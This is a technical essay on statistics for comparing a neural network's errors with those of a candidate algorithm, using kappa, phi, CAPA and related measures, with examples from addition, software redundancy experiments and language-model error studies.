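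### The same pair on different items

κ can change a great deal even if neither system does. Take the version of the lookahead rule that never carries when in doubt, which fails 4.5% of random three-digit sums. Suppose that a network errs on 80% of the sums that this candidate fails and on 5% of the rest. Out of 1,000 random sums, the candidate fails 45, and the network errs on 36 of these and on about 48 others. κ is 0.53.

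The investigator could instead write 1,000 sums, 500 of which the candidate gets wrong. If the network behaved as before, it would get 400 of those and 25 of the others wrong, and κ would be 0.75.

| Items the candidate fails | Network's accuracy | κ |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5% | 92% | 0.53 |
| 10% | 88% | 0.68 |
| 25% | 76% | 0.76 |
| 50% | 58% | 0.75 |
| 90% | 28% | 0.42 |

The copy probability is 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75 in every row. κ is lower in the first row because the network's unexplained errors, though rare, are spread over so many items that they outnumber those the candidate predicted. κ falls again in the last row because 18% of all items are now ones that the candidate gets wrong and the network gets right.

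Medical researchers call this the effect of *prevalence*, the share of cases that belong to a given category. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agree on 53 of 60 eyes. In the original data, 52 of the agreements are "yes" and only one is "no", and κ is 0.18. If the 53 agreements were instead split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", κ would be 0.77. According to *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, the problem also occurs when one rater favours a category.

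The addition network's κ of 0.53 on random sums is as valid as its κ of 0.75 on the balanced set. The candidate predicts less than half of the network's errors on random sums, which matters to anyone trying to explain those errors. The balanced set is better for finding out how the network responds to the sums that the candidate fails. But its κ depends on the 80% and 5% rates staying the same, which may not happen if the newly written sums are harder in some other way.

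Two κ values from different item sets are therefore not comparable, even for the same network and candidate. Verbal labels for κ have the same weakness. *HumanVQA* uses a common scale on which 0.21 to 0.40 is "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". On this scale, a new worksheet would move the addition network from moderate to substantial agreement, and the 0.27 from the previous example would be only fair, although it is the highest possible value. Safak (2020), in *Min-Mid-Max Scaling, Limits of Agreement, and Agreement Score*, calls such guidelines arbitrary because they don't account for how often each rater uses each category.

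### Other scores from the same counts

Several other measures use the same four counts. The table gives their values for the examples so far. *Predicted errors* are the items that the candidate fails.

| | Both 75% accurate, 60 joint errors | Network (75%) makes every error of a 95% candidate | Addition network, candidate fails 4.5% | Addition network, candidate fails 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
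| Phi correlation | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Rescaled κ | 0.47 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Yule's *Q* | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Share of predicted errors that occur | 60% | 100% | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the network's errors that the candidate predicted | 60% | 20% | 43% | 94% |

**Phi** is the ordinary Pearson correlation of the two sets of right/wrong marks:

φ = (*nj* − *ab*) / √[*a*(*n* − *a*) *b*(*n* − *b*)].

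φ equals κ when the accuracies are the same and is further from zero when they differ, unless both coefficients are zero. Geirhos and colleagues left φ out on the grounds that correlation is not a suitable measure of agreement. This is a serious objection for numerical ratings, since two raters can correlate perfectly although one always gives two points more. It does not apply to right/wrong marks, because φ can only be 1 if the two systems err on exactly the same items. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* groups κ and φ together as measures of association, as opposed to raw agreement. A measure of raw agreement would be of little use here, because two unrelated systems with 95% accuracy would already get 0.81 on one such measure, *G*, which is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements.

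Chicco and colleagues recommend φ, which machine-learning researchers usually call the Matthews correlation coefficient, over κ for judging how well a classifier's predictions match the truth. Treating the candidate's failures as predictions of the network's errors is much the same task, so φ is a reasonable choice. But φ still depends on the item set, rising from 0.56 to 0.76 in the last two columns. *Factoring a 2 x 2 contingency table* shows why: φ is the difference between two error rates, here 80% and 5%, multiplied by a factor that depends on how many errors each system makes.

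φ is also convenient for working out joint errors. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the share of joint errors as

*xy* + φ √[*x*(1 − *x*) *y*(1 − *y*)].

One study examined pairs of language models that judge whether claims are true, and counted the false claims that both models accepted. With one method of reading the models' judgements from their internal activity, φ averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The share of false claims that both accepted hardly differed, at 9.8% and 8.9%, because it also depends on each model's overall error rate. A difference in φ may therefore correspond to very few additional joint errors.

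**Rescaled κ** is κ divided by the highest value that the two accuracies allow. Gorbett and colleagues do the same with φ, and for positive values the result is identical, since both reduce to

(*nj* − *ab*) / (*n* × min(*a*, *b*) − *ab*).

Safak's version also handles scores below chance, dividing them by the largest shortfall that the accuracies allow. The idea is to remove disagreement that the raters could not have avoided, given how often each uses each category. Cohen considered this in 1960 and opposed it on the grounds, as Safak quotes him, that disagreement of this kind is still disagreement.

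Whether Cohen's objection applies depends on the hypothesis. If the candidate is supposed to explain all of the network's errors, the 80 errors it missed in the second column count against it, and a rescaled κ of 1.00 is misleading. But if the hypothesis is only that the network runs the candidate's procedure and also has another source of errors, such as misaligned numbers, it predicts a rescaled κ of 1.00. The plain κ of 0.27 would then make a result that fits the hypothesis look like a failure.

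Rescaling works badly when one system makes very few errors. If the candidate fails just one of 400 items and a network with 75% accuracy fails it too, the rescaled κ is 1.00, while κ itself is about 0.01. Even if the two systems' errors were unrelated, the network would have a one-in-four chance of failing that item.

**Yule's *Q***, which Kuncheva and Whitaker also describe, is the product of the two agreement cells minus the product of the two disagreement cells, divided by the sum of the two products. It doesn't depend on the mix of items as long as the two error rates of 80% and 5% stay the same. However, *Q* is 1 whenever either disagreement cell is empty, so a candidate that predicts only a fifth of the network's errors can get the same score as one that predicts all of them.

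**The two easiest measures to understand** are *j*/*a*, the share of predicted errors that occur, and *j*/*b*, the share of the network's errors that the candidate predicted. A low *j*/*a* means that the network often succeeds on items where the candidate predicts an error, which is evidence against the candidate unless its scope is narrower than the investigator thought. A low *j*/*b* means only that the candidate is incomplete.

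The item mix affects *j*/*a* and *j*/*b* differently. When the investigator replaced random sums with the balanced set, *j*/*a* stayed at 80%, while *j*/*b* rose from 43% to 94%. The same thing happens with medical tests. *Sensitivity* is the share of ill people whom a test detects, and *specificity* is the share of healthy people whom it clears. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* explains that researchers can treat both as stable, but that the share of positive results that are correct rises as the disease becomes more common. The items that the candidate fails correspond to the ill people, and the network's errors correspond to positive results, so *j*/*a* is the sensitivity and *j*/*b* is the share of positive results that are correct.

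Neither share corrects for chance. A *j*/*a* of 80% would show no association between the two sets of errors if the network also erred on 80% of the items that the candidate gets right. The investigator should therefore report the network's error rate on those items next to *j*/*a*. In the addition example that rate is 5%, and subtracting it from 80% gives the copy probability of 0.75.

Some scores leave out the items that both systems get right, on the grounds that easy items provide little evidence about procedure. One is the Jaccard coefficient, *j* / (*a* + *b* − *j*), which is 60/140 or 0.43 in the first example. Its value depends on whether the investigator counts errors or successes. Counting successes instead gives 260/340, or 0.76, whereas κ, φ and *Q* stay the same. Brusco, Cradit and Steinley (2021), in *A comparison of 71 binary similarity coefficients*, simulated 100,000 pairs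 of random yes/no lists for each of 15 combinations of how common "yes" was. They sorted the coefficients into two groups by how closely their values rose and fell together. The groups for rare "yes" answers had almost nothing in common with those for frequent ones, so two scores that rise and fall together on a hard test may not do so on an easy one.

For a candidate algorithm, *j*/*a* and the network's error rate on the remaining items are usually the most informative pair to report. Adding *j*/*b* from a random sample of items shows what share of the network's ordinary errors the candidate covers. κ is better for comparing several networks or candidates with similar accuracies on one fixed set of items, or for comparing a result with earlier work that used κ. It needs to be reported with both accuracies and a confidence interval. Rescaled κ is worth adding when the hypothesis allows for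 other errors and the candidate fails enough items to make the value stable. Printing the four counts alongside any score takes one line and lets readers calculate the others.

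## Measuring agreement on the wrong answer given

The four counts used to calculate κ depend only on whether each answer is right or wrong, so two pupils who write 700 and 591 for 201 + 399 count as agreeing. Two systems that fail exactly the same items have a κ of 1 even if they never give the same wrong answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, illustrate the problem with two models that are wrong on every item. But κ is then 0/0, as it is for two perfect systems, so the example needs both models to get at least one item right.

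To compare measures that take the answers into account, suppose the 400 addition problems from before are multiple-choice questions. Each offers the correct sum and three wrong ones: one 100 too low, one 100 too high and one 10 too high. The candidate and the network each get 300 right, and they have 60 joint errors, so κ is still 0.47. They choose the same wrong sum on 36 of the 60 joint errors.

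### Three measures for multiple-choice answers

The simplest measure is *agreement when both err*, the share of joint errors on which the two wrong answers are the same. Here it is 36/60, or 0.60. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured it on two large sets of language-model answers and compared it with the value expected if models picked wrong options at random, which is 1/3 if there are three wrong options. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, the average over all pairs was 0.60. Among 349 models on another, where most questions had ten options, it was 0.423, compared with 0.127 for random choice.

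*Misclassification agreement* (MA), from Xu, Bikakis and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems*, is Cohen's kappa computed on the joint errors alone, with the wrong answers as categories:

MA = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is agreement when both err. To get *p*ₑ, one takes each kind of wrong answer, multiplies the two systems' shares of joint errors on which they gave it, and adds up the products. Suppose the joint errors look like this:

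| | Network 100 too low | Network 100 too high | Network 10 too high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate 100 too low | 34 | 7 | 4 | 45 |
| Candidate 100 too high | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Candidate 10 too high | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Total | 45 | 9 | 6 | 60 |

Both systems choose the low sum on 75% of the joint errors, so *p*ₑ = 0.75² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.595, and MA is only 0.01. If each had chosen the three kinds of wrong answer equally often, *p*ₑ would be 1/3 and the same 36 matches would give an MA of 0.40.

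MA can't test a candidate that makes only one kind of mistake, such as one whose wrong answers are always 100 too low. In that case *p*ₑ equals *p*ₒ, so MA is 0 however often the network makes the same mistake, or 0/0 if the network makes no other kind. A better test for such a candidate is whether the network's answers are 100 too low more often on the items where the candidate predicts this than among the network's other errors.

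The third measure, *Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement* (CAPA), comes from Goel and colleagues and covers all items. In its simple form, observed agreement is the share of items on which the two systems give the same answer, right or wrong, which is (260 + 36)/400 = 0.74. With accuracies *A* and *B* and *w* wrong options per item, expected agreement is

*AB* + (1 − *A*)(1 − *B*)/*w*,

or 0.5625 + 0.0625/3 = 0.583. CAPA then has the same form as κ: (0.74 − 0.583) / (1 − 0.583) = 0.38. With only one wrong option per item, it equals κ.

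| | Each wrong option chosen equally often | Low sum chosen on 75% of joint errors |
|---|---|---|
| κ | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Agreement when both err | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| CAPA | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| MA | 0.40 | 0.01 |

CAPA combines agreement on which items are wrong with agreement on the wrong answers. In the example, it would be 0.52 if all 60 wrong answers matched and still 0.16 if none did. A combined score is convenient for ranking many pairs of models, but someone testing a candidate usually needs to know which kind of agreement is missing.

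The full version of CAPA uses the probabilities that each model assigns to the options. The observed agreement on an item is the sum, over the options, of the product of the two models' probabilities. The average probability of the correct option replaces accuracy. Goel and colleagues give an example with two questions, each with two options. One model gives the first option probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 on the first and second questions, and the other gives it 0.7 and 0.6. The first option is right only on the first question, so both models get one right and one wrong, and κ is 1. The observed agreement is the average of 0.66 and 0.56, which is 0.61. Both models give the correct option an average probability of 0.55, so the expected agreement is 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505, and CAPA is 0.21.

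If the candidate gives a definite answer to every item, the observed agreement is the average probability the network assigns to the candidate's answers. This average can reveal a tendency towards the predicted mistake even on items where the network's top answer is different. However, uncertainty lowers the score. On a test with two options per item, a model that always gives the correct option a probability of 0.6 has a CAPA of 0 with an exact copy of itself.

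MA and κ can also diverge widely. Xu and colleagues compared people and image classifiers on 14 sets of altered images and found many pairs with a high κ and a low MA, mostly on heavily distorted images that both systems usually got wrong. Pairs with a low κ and a high MA tended to be accurate. Accurate systems have few joint errors, so their MA may be calculated from very little data.

### When one wrong option is tempting

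Kim and colleagues' random baseline and CAPA both assume that wrong answers spread evenly over the wrong options. Goel and colleagues argue that this is the only possible assumption for multiple-choice questions, because the options can appear in any order, so "option B" has no consistent meaning across questions. This is a good reason not to use the letters as categories, but it doesn't make the wrong options within a question equally likely to be chosen.

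Suppose every question has one tempting wrong option and two others. When a system is wrong, it picks the tempting option 75% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. Two such systems, choosing independently, will agree on 0.75² + 2 × 0.125² = 59% of the questions they both get wrong. Kim and colleagues found 60% agreement on the leaderboard with three wrong options. They also found that, with accuracy held constant, models from the same developer agreed there only about two percentage points more often than other pairs. Most of the agreement may therefore come from the questions, or from training data that nearly all the models share. But two Llama models, one apparently built on the other, agreed on 97% of the questions they both got wrong.

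People's wrong answers can be even more concentrated. *Determining the degree of randomness in multiple-choice question distractors* (2026) examined physics students' answers to questions about force and motion. On the seven hardest, an average of 88% to 89% of the wrong answers matched a known misconception. Two students answering independently would therefore choose the same wrong option on at least 77% of the questions they both got wrong. In *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?* (2026), when a model's most common answer to a question was wrong, that answer typically made up between two thirds and three quarters of the model's wrong answers to the question. By contrast, *Mind's Eye* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, found that models' errors were spread roughly evenly, with no sign that models chose the wrong options designed to mislead them more often than the others.

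A model may also favour a position in the list of options. *ADAGE* (2026), a test of reasoning about proverbs, found that the smallest Gemma 3 model chose option D 89.6% of the time. Two models with this habit would agree on roughly 80% or more of their joint errors from the habit alone. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, controlled for such habits by shuffling each model's wrong letters among the joint errors and counting how often the two models still matched. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same wrong option on 10 of 15 joint errors, or 67%, compared with 31% after shuffling. For Claude Opus 4.7 the figures were 50% and 27%, but with only 12 joint errors the difference could easily be chance.

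Neither MA nor Ding's shuffling corrects for the most tempting wrong answer changing from question to question. In the addition example, the low sum might be tempting on a third of the problems, the high one on another third, and the remaining one on the rest. Each system would then choose all three kinds equally often, and MA would be about 0.39 even if the systems chose independently on each problem. A better baseline has to be specific to each question, and one can estimate it from other models' answers.

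Some questions also have faults that lead every model to the same wrong answer. *FinExam-10K* (2026) tested 17 models on 10,198 finance exam questions, and all 17 failed 188 of them. Of those 188, 141 lacked information needed to answer, such as a table or the description of a case. Matching answers to such questions reveal little about how a model does finance.

### Open-ended answers

LeGris and colleagues point out that the wrong options in a multiple-choice test limit which errors it can reveal. Their participants could submit any solution to a puzzle, and 22.3% of the wrong attempts the researchers modelled fitted none of their seven error categories. A network doing addition can likewise write any number, while a candidate algorithm usually predicts one exact number.

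For open-ended answers, Goel and colleagues recommend a version of CAPA that assumes independent systems never give the same wrong answer, so expected agreement is the product of the accuracies. The addition example would then score (0.74 − 0.5625) / (1 − 0.5625) = 0.41. This assumption is reasonable if wrong answers could be anything, but many are close to the correct one. In *DecoyCount* (2026), models counted objects in images designed to suggest a particular wrong number. In five families of tasks, 61.5% to 81.4% of the errors were that number. If miscounts otherwise fell evenly on the ten nearest numbers, about 10% would match by chance.

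Exact matching also requires an exact answer key. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test of multiplication, reported that no model could multiply two nine-digit numbers in May 2025, but JavaScript had rounded the expected answer, so the test would have marked a correct answer wrong. Candidate programs need exact arithmetic on integers of any size, which Python has by default.

### Long addition in 2025 models

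Bie and colleagues, at Google, applied this kind of scoring to a large set of addition errors. They generated 100 pairs of random numbers for each length from 1 to 100 digits, 10,000 problems in all, and asked each model for just the answer. They removed commas and, if a response contained several numbers, kept the one closest to the correct sum. This lenient rule may slightly favour small errors over large ones. Accuracy fell well below 100% on long numbers for every model, except when Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code.

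They then applied three rules to each wrong answer, in this order:

1. An answer at least 50% longer than the correct one is a *runaway* error.
2. An answer is a *misalignment* error if its first six digits match the sum obtained by shifting one number sideways by up to ten places. Answers that just repeat one of the two numbers don't count.
3. For a *close-carry* error, only the first wrong digit from the left matters. It must be one too high where the column to its right adds up to 9, or one too low where that column adds up to 10. Column totals include any incoming carry.

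The close-carry rule accepts 391 for 246 + 155 because the leading digit is one too low and the tens, including the carry from the units, add up to 10. A test that required an exact match with the lookahead program's answer, 301, would reject it.

| Model | Share of errors that are misalignments or close carries |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% |
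| GPT-4o | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% |

Models with similar totals made different errors. Most of Claude Opus 4.1's were close carries, while most of Gemini 2.5 Pro's were misalignments. The Gemini and Gemma models usually shifted a number by one place, but Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-4o most often shifted it by three. This fits the way Claude and the GPT models appear to process digits in groups of three, and the others one at a time. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three. A candidate algorithm that shifts numbers by one such group therefore predicts the size of the shift in advance, which makes a match more convincing than one found by trying 20 different shifts.

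No one appears to have published a repeat of this analysis on newer models, and the shares may have changed. *LLM Mental Math* reports that in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 multiplications right, including those with nine-digit numbers. The closest later work on addition is Dalton's *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), which studies a much smaller model, Olmo-3-7B. Dalton read the carries from the model's internal activity, then altered that activity to flip a single carry and checked whether the model wrote exactly the answer that the flipped carry implies. One method produced that answer in 12.5% of 64 cases with the fully trained model, and another never did. The model may therefore not use the carries that Dalton read when it produces its answer, or the methods may have changed the wrong part of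 its activity.

### How often a random error fits a rule

A match is strong evidence only if errors from other sources would rarely fit the same rule. For misalignment, the chance rate is 0.002%, which is the 20 possible shifts divided by the roughly one million possible six-digit beginnings.

The chance rate for close carries is much higher. In a sum of two random numbers, a column adds up to 9 about 9.5% of the time and to 10 just as often, so the column to the right of the first wrong digit has one of these sums in about 19% of cases. In those cases, one of the nine possible wrong digits fits the rule, so the chance rate is 0.19/9, or about 2%.

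Both figures assume that wrong digits are random, which is doubtful. According to *Close enough?*, earlier work found that errors in ten-digit addition were often off by one. If every error were off by one, in either direction with equal probability, 9.5% would fit the close-carry rule by chance. When small Qwen3.5 models made multiplication errors, a wrong tens digit was 12.7 times more likely to be an even distance from the correct digit than an odd one. An investigator should therefore check how a network's errors are distributed before choosing a chance rate.

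Bie and colleagues plotted the size of the first digit error against the total of the column to its right. The errors were concentrated where the digit was one too low next to a column totalling 10 or one too high next to a column totalling 9. If the models were simply prone to being off by one, the errors would have occurred next to columns with any total.

The chance rate determines how strongly a match supports the candidate. A match multiplies the odds in favour of the candidate by the probability of a match if the network follows the candidate's procedure, divided by the probability of a match if it doesn't. This factor can't exceed one divided by the chance rate.

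| Match | Chance rate | Largest factor |
|---|---|---|
| Tempting option that attracts 75% of wrong answers | 75% | 1.3 |
| One of three equally attractive wrong options | 33% | 3 |
| Close carry, if all errors are off by one | 9.5% | 11 |
| Close carry, if wrong digits are random | 2% | 47 |
| Six-digit misalignment | 0.002% | 50,000 |

These factors apply to a single match. The factors for several matches can be multiplied only if the matches are independent, and a systematic error, such as being off by one, would affect all of them.

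The factor of 50,000 is also too high in practice, because the realistic alternative to misalignment is another faulty procedure, not a random number. For example, if the shift is six places or more, the first six digits of the shifted sum are usually those of one of the two numbers. An answer that begins by copying one number and then continues with something else would be counted as a misalignment. This probably matters little here, since most models shifted mainly by one or three places, but a stricter rule would exclude the longer shifts.

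The chance rate can also correct the share of errors that a rule explains. If a rule fits a share *m* of the errors and has a chance rate *c*, the corrected share is (*m* − *c*) / (1 − *c*). For GPT-5, a chance rate of 2% lowers the combined share from 62.9% to about 62%, and a rate of 9.5% lowers it to 59%. In the multiple-choice example, the correction lowers 60% to 40% if wrong answers are spread evenly across the options, and to about 1% if 75% of them fall on one option.

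### Partial matches and overlapping rules

Even a correct candidate may rarely predict the exact wrong answer. In Bie and colleagues' test with 15 close carries, carrying errors seemed to occur largely independently, with the same probability at each close carry. If a network works exactly this way and gets half the problems right, about 71% of its wrong answers will contain a single carrying error, which could be at any of the 15 places. The best guess at the exact wrong answer would then be right about 5% of the time. Two such networks would give the same wrong answer on only about 3% of their joint errors, although they follow the same procedure. A candidate of this kind therefore has to be tested on whether the errors occur at the predicted places, as in the close-carry rule.

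Counting the digits two answers share is a poor alternative. If two answers to a 75-digit sum each contain one wrong digit, they agree on at least 73 digits, or 97%, even if the errors have nothing in common. Partial credit should depend only on how each answer differs from the correct one, such as the position and value of the first wrong digit.

The length of the required match is a compromise. Requiring more than six digits would miss misalignments that are soon followed by another error, and each digit fewer makes accidental matches ten times as common. With three digits, the misalignment rule would have a chance rate of about 2%, the same as the close-carry rule.

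When an answer fits two rules, the order in which the rules are applied determines which one it is counted under. Across all the models, 8,081 answers fitted only the misalignment rule, 9,347 only the close-carry rule, and 543 both, so the order affects 3% of these answers. When the overlap is larger, the investigator can report a range for each rule, which here would be 8,081 to 8,624 misalignments and 9,347 to 9,890 close carries.

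If each answer needs a single label, the rule with the lower chance rate should come first. At a rate of 2%, about 180 of the 8,624 possible misalignments would also pass as close carries by chance, while hardly any of the carrying errors would pass as misalignments. Bie and colleagues' order therefore makes sense. The actual overlap of 543 is three times this estimate, which is another sign that wrong digits are not random.

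## Agreement expected from shared difficulty and lost to random slips

If a candidate algorithm and a network each solve 300 of 400 addition problems and share 60 errors, their κ is 0.47. Interpreting this score requires two reference values. The lower one is the κ that an unrelated system would get from shared difficulty alone. The upper one is the κ that a network following the candidate's procedure could still reach despite random slips. Both values depend on the items and the network, so the investigator has to estimate them for each comparison.

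### Unrelated programs that fail together

The theory behind the lower value comes from engineers who wanted reliable software for aircraft and nuclear reactors. They proposed that several teams write the same program separately and that the versions vote on each output. This works best if the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that writing the versions separately does not guarantee this.

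For each input *x*, let θ(*x*) be the share of all programmers who might take on the job whose programs would fail on *x*. This share measures how difficult the input is. Two programs picked at random both fail on *x* with probability θ(*x*)². Over all inputs, a single program's failure rate *p* is the average of θ, and the rate of joint failures is the average of θ². Independent failures would give a joint rate of only *p*². The difference is the variance of θ:

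average of θ² − (average of θ)² = Var(θ).

A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. So when difficulty varies, even programs written independently tend to fail on the same inputs.

This difference is also the covariance of the two programs' right/wrong marks, so the covariance formula for κ applies. With equal failure rates, one minus the expected agreement is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives

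κ = Var(θ) / [*p*(1 − *p*)].

Suppose 200 of the 400 sums are so easy that no system fails them, and every system fails each of the other 200 with probability 0.5. Then *p* is 0.25, the average of θ² is 0.125, and the variance is 0.125 − 0.0625 = 0.0625. Two unrelated systems reach a κ of 0.0625 / 0.1875, or 0.33. They share 50 errors on average, compared with 25 under the usual chance correction. The 60 joint errors in the first example would be only 10 more than difficulty alone produces.

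More extreme mixes of easy and hard items could produce any κ up to 1. If every system fails the same half of the items and passes the rest, unrelated systems agree perfectly, so even κ = 1 does not by itself rule out shared difficulty.

Different items may also be hard for the network and the candidate. The covariance of their two difficulties then replaces the variance of θ, and it can be negative. Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, describes two reactor-protection programs with faults in similar functions. One fault could only produce a 1 where the answer was 0, and the other only a 0 where the answer was 1, so the two never caused a failure on the same input. Similarly, two networks that both look exactly one column ahead will fail on entirely different sums if one always carries when that column leaves the carry undecided and the other never does. Their κ on random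 three-digit sums is −0.05.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs for the same simplified anti-missile system and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random test cases and recorded a failure if any of its 241 results differed from those of a well-tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases.

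If the programs failed independently at these rates, two or more would fail together in about 127 cases. In the experiment, this happened in 1,255 cases, including two in which eight programs failed.

κ barely registers this. Putting the published counts into the Eckhardt–Lee formula gives a κ of only about 0.02 for two programs picked at random, even though pairs of programs failed together about 36 times as often as chance predicts. When failures are very rare, *p*(1 − *p*) is much larger than the variance of θ, so even strong dependence produces a low score. Some pairs were far above the average. One program failed 323 times, and another, which failed 936 times, failed in every one of those cases. Their κ is 0.51.

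Similar mistakes explain only some of the joint failures. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which is true in exact arithmetic but not with limited precision. This fault caused between 71 and 206 failures in each of their programs, but it made more than one program fail in only eight cases. Conversely, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports that many joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in completely different parts of the programs. Joint errors therefore don't reliably show whether programs share a faulty step.

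Bishop offers a partial explanation for the second pattern. The anti-missile task combines many conditions with "or", so a program that gets one condition wrong still gives the right result if another condition is true. Internal errors become visible only on inputs where all the other conditions are false, and these inputs are the same for every program. By his analysis, this *error masking* alone could make joint failures ten to a hundred times as frequent as they would be by chance. Asking for the full sum avoids this masking in arithmetic. If the question were only whether the sum exceeds 500, most wrong digits would not change the answer, and the visible errors of any two systems would cluster near 500.

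Critics objected that the students' methods were too casual and that stricter development would have led to a different result. Knight and Leveson replied that a NASA study reached the same conclusion with 20 programs written under a method close to the one the critics recommended.

### Trivial and impossible images

Neural networks that classify images show the same effect. In *Trivial or Impossible*, Meding, Schulze Buschoff and colleagues (2021) trained networks that each differed from a base network in one respect, such as the architecture, training method or random starting weights. They tested them on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Each network's κ with the base network was about 0.7. Using a completely different architecture lowered κ no more than random variation in the hardware did.

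Shared difficulty accounts for most of this agreement. In one comparison, all 13 networks got the same 48.2% of the images right and the same 14.3% wrong. Their average accuracy was 69%, so they got the remaining images wrong about 44% of the time. Even if those images were all equally hard and the networks made errors on them independently, the Eckhardt–Lee formula would give a κ of 0.57.

Meding and colleagues then compared 11 existing networks chosen to be as different as possible. For 46.0% of the images, at least 10 of the networks were right ("trivial"), and for 11.5%, at least 10 were wrong ("impossible"). Only the other 42.5% could show much difference between the networks. People who saw one trivial and one impossible image could tell which was which 81% of the time, so the difficulty must be partly visible in the image. Wrong labels explained only a small part of the difficulty.

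When Meding and colleagues removed the trivial and impossible images, κ dropped sharply, to almost zero for many pairs. They selected the images using the networks' own answers, which lowers κ somewhat even without any real difference in procedure. When *m* unrelated networks are compared only on items that the same number of them fail, κ is −1/(*m* − 1), or −0.08 for 13 networks. This is too small to explain a fall from 0.7, so most of the original agreement came from the trivial and impossible images. It remains unclear whether the images that every network fails are hard for any system or trigger a fault that all current networks share.

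### Comparing items of equal difficulty

The most direct remedy is to divide the items into groups, or *strata*, of similar difficulty and compare the two systems within each. In the example, the candidate and the network each fail 100 of the 200 hard sums, and both fail on 60 of them. Within this stratum, 50 joint errors are expected by chance, and κ is 0.20 instead of 0.47. The easy stratum provides no evidence because it contains no errors.

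The strata can be based on item features, such as the number of digits or carries, or on the results of other models. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) scores each item by the share of models other than the one under test that answer it correctly. With four models in total, this score can take only four values: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Items within such coarse strata still differ quite a lot in difficulty, so some of their agreement will come from difficulty.

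Shuffling gives a lower reference value for any score, including those that compare wrong answers:

1. Within each stratum, reassign the network's right/wrong marks to the items at random.
2. Recompute the score against the candidate's unshuffled marks.
3. Repeat this a few thousand times.

The average of the shuffled scores is the lower reference value, and their spread shows how far chance could move the score. In the example, the shuffled data have 50 joint errors on average, and only about 4 in 1,000 shuffles reach 60. If the investigator ignored the strata and shuffled across all 400 sums, the average would be 25 and practically no shuffle would reach 60, so moderate evidence for the candidate would look overwhelming.

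Strata based on other models can also remove too much agreement. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed data on language models that seemed to agree more than their accuracies would explain. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that predicts each answer from the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. Once they included difficulty, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

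This does not necessarily mean that the models were never unusually alike. Jo and colleagues repeated the analysis using only OpenAI's models, which one would expect to resemble each other, and found almost no excess agreement among them. The excess reappeared as they added models from other developers. When the data include only similar models, the method treats everything they all get wrong as difficult, including errors that come from a shared habit. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible description of the items can account for any pattern of agreement. The investigator should therefore decide how to measure difficulty before looking at the scores.

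Grouping sums by how hard other language models find them is a serious problem for testing the lookahead rule. Three-digit sums whose tens digits add up to 9 may be hard for most language models because those models look only one column ahead. The strata would then put these sums together and remove the agreement that supports the rule. A difficulty score from people, who add from right to left, would avoid this. Another option is to use features that the rule doesn't mention, such as the size of the digits or the total number of carries.

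A related mistake is to let the tested systems contribute to the difficulty score. *Same Answer, Different Reasons* (2026), a study of language models that answer questions in two languages, had to adjust for difficulty this way and notes that doing so removes part of the effect under study. The adjusted value is therefore a lower bound. Without an independent measure of difficulty, the investigator can report both the adjusted and unadjusted values.

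### Wrong answers that a question invites

Strata correct for how often systems fail an item, but some items also make one particular wrong answer more likely. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, estimate this effect separately for each question. They gave ten sets of questions to 38 models, five times each, and counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer. They used the wrong answers of the other 36 models to estimate how often that would happen anyway.

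For one question, let *b*ₐ be the number of times the other models gave the wrong answer *a*, and let *B* be their total number of wrong answers. The chance that two of these wrong answers, picked at random, are the same is

*h* = Σ *b*ₐ(*b*ₐ − 1) / [*B*(*B* − 1)].

Suppose the other models gave ten wrong answers to 147 + 255: 302 six times, 392 three times and 412 once. Then *h* is (30 + 6 + 0) / 90 = 0.40. The formula needs at least two wrong answers per question.

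Tieman and Markou's observed score is the share of items on which both systems give the same wrong answer, out of all items that at least one of them gets wrong. If the two systems' error rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and *h̄* is the average of *h* over the questions, the expected value is

expected = *h̄* × *p*₁*p*₂ / (*p*₁ + *p*₂ − *p*₁*p*₂).

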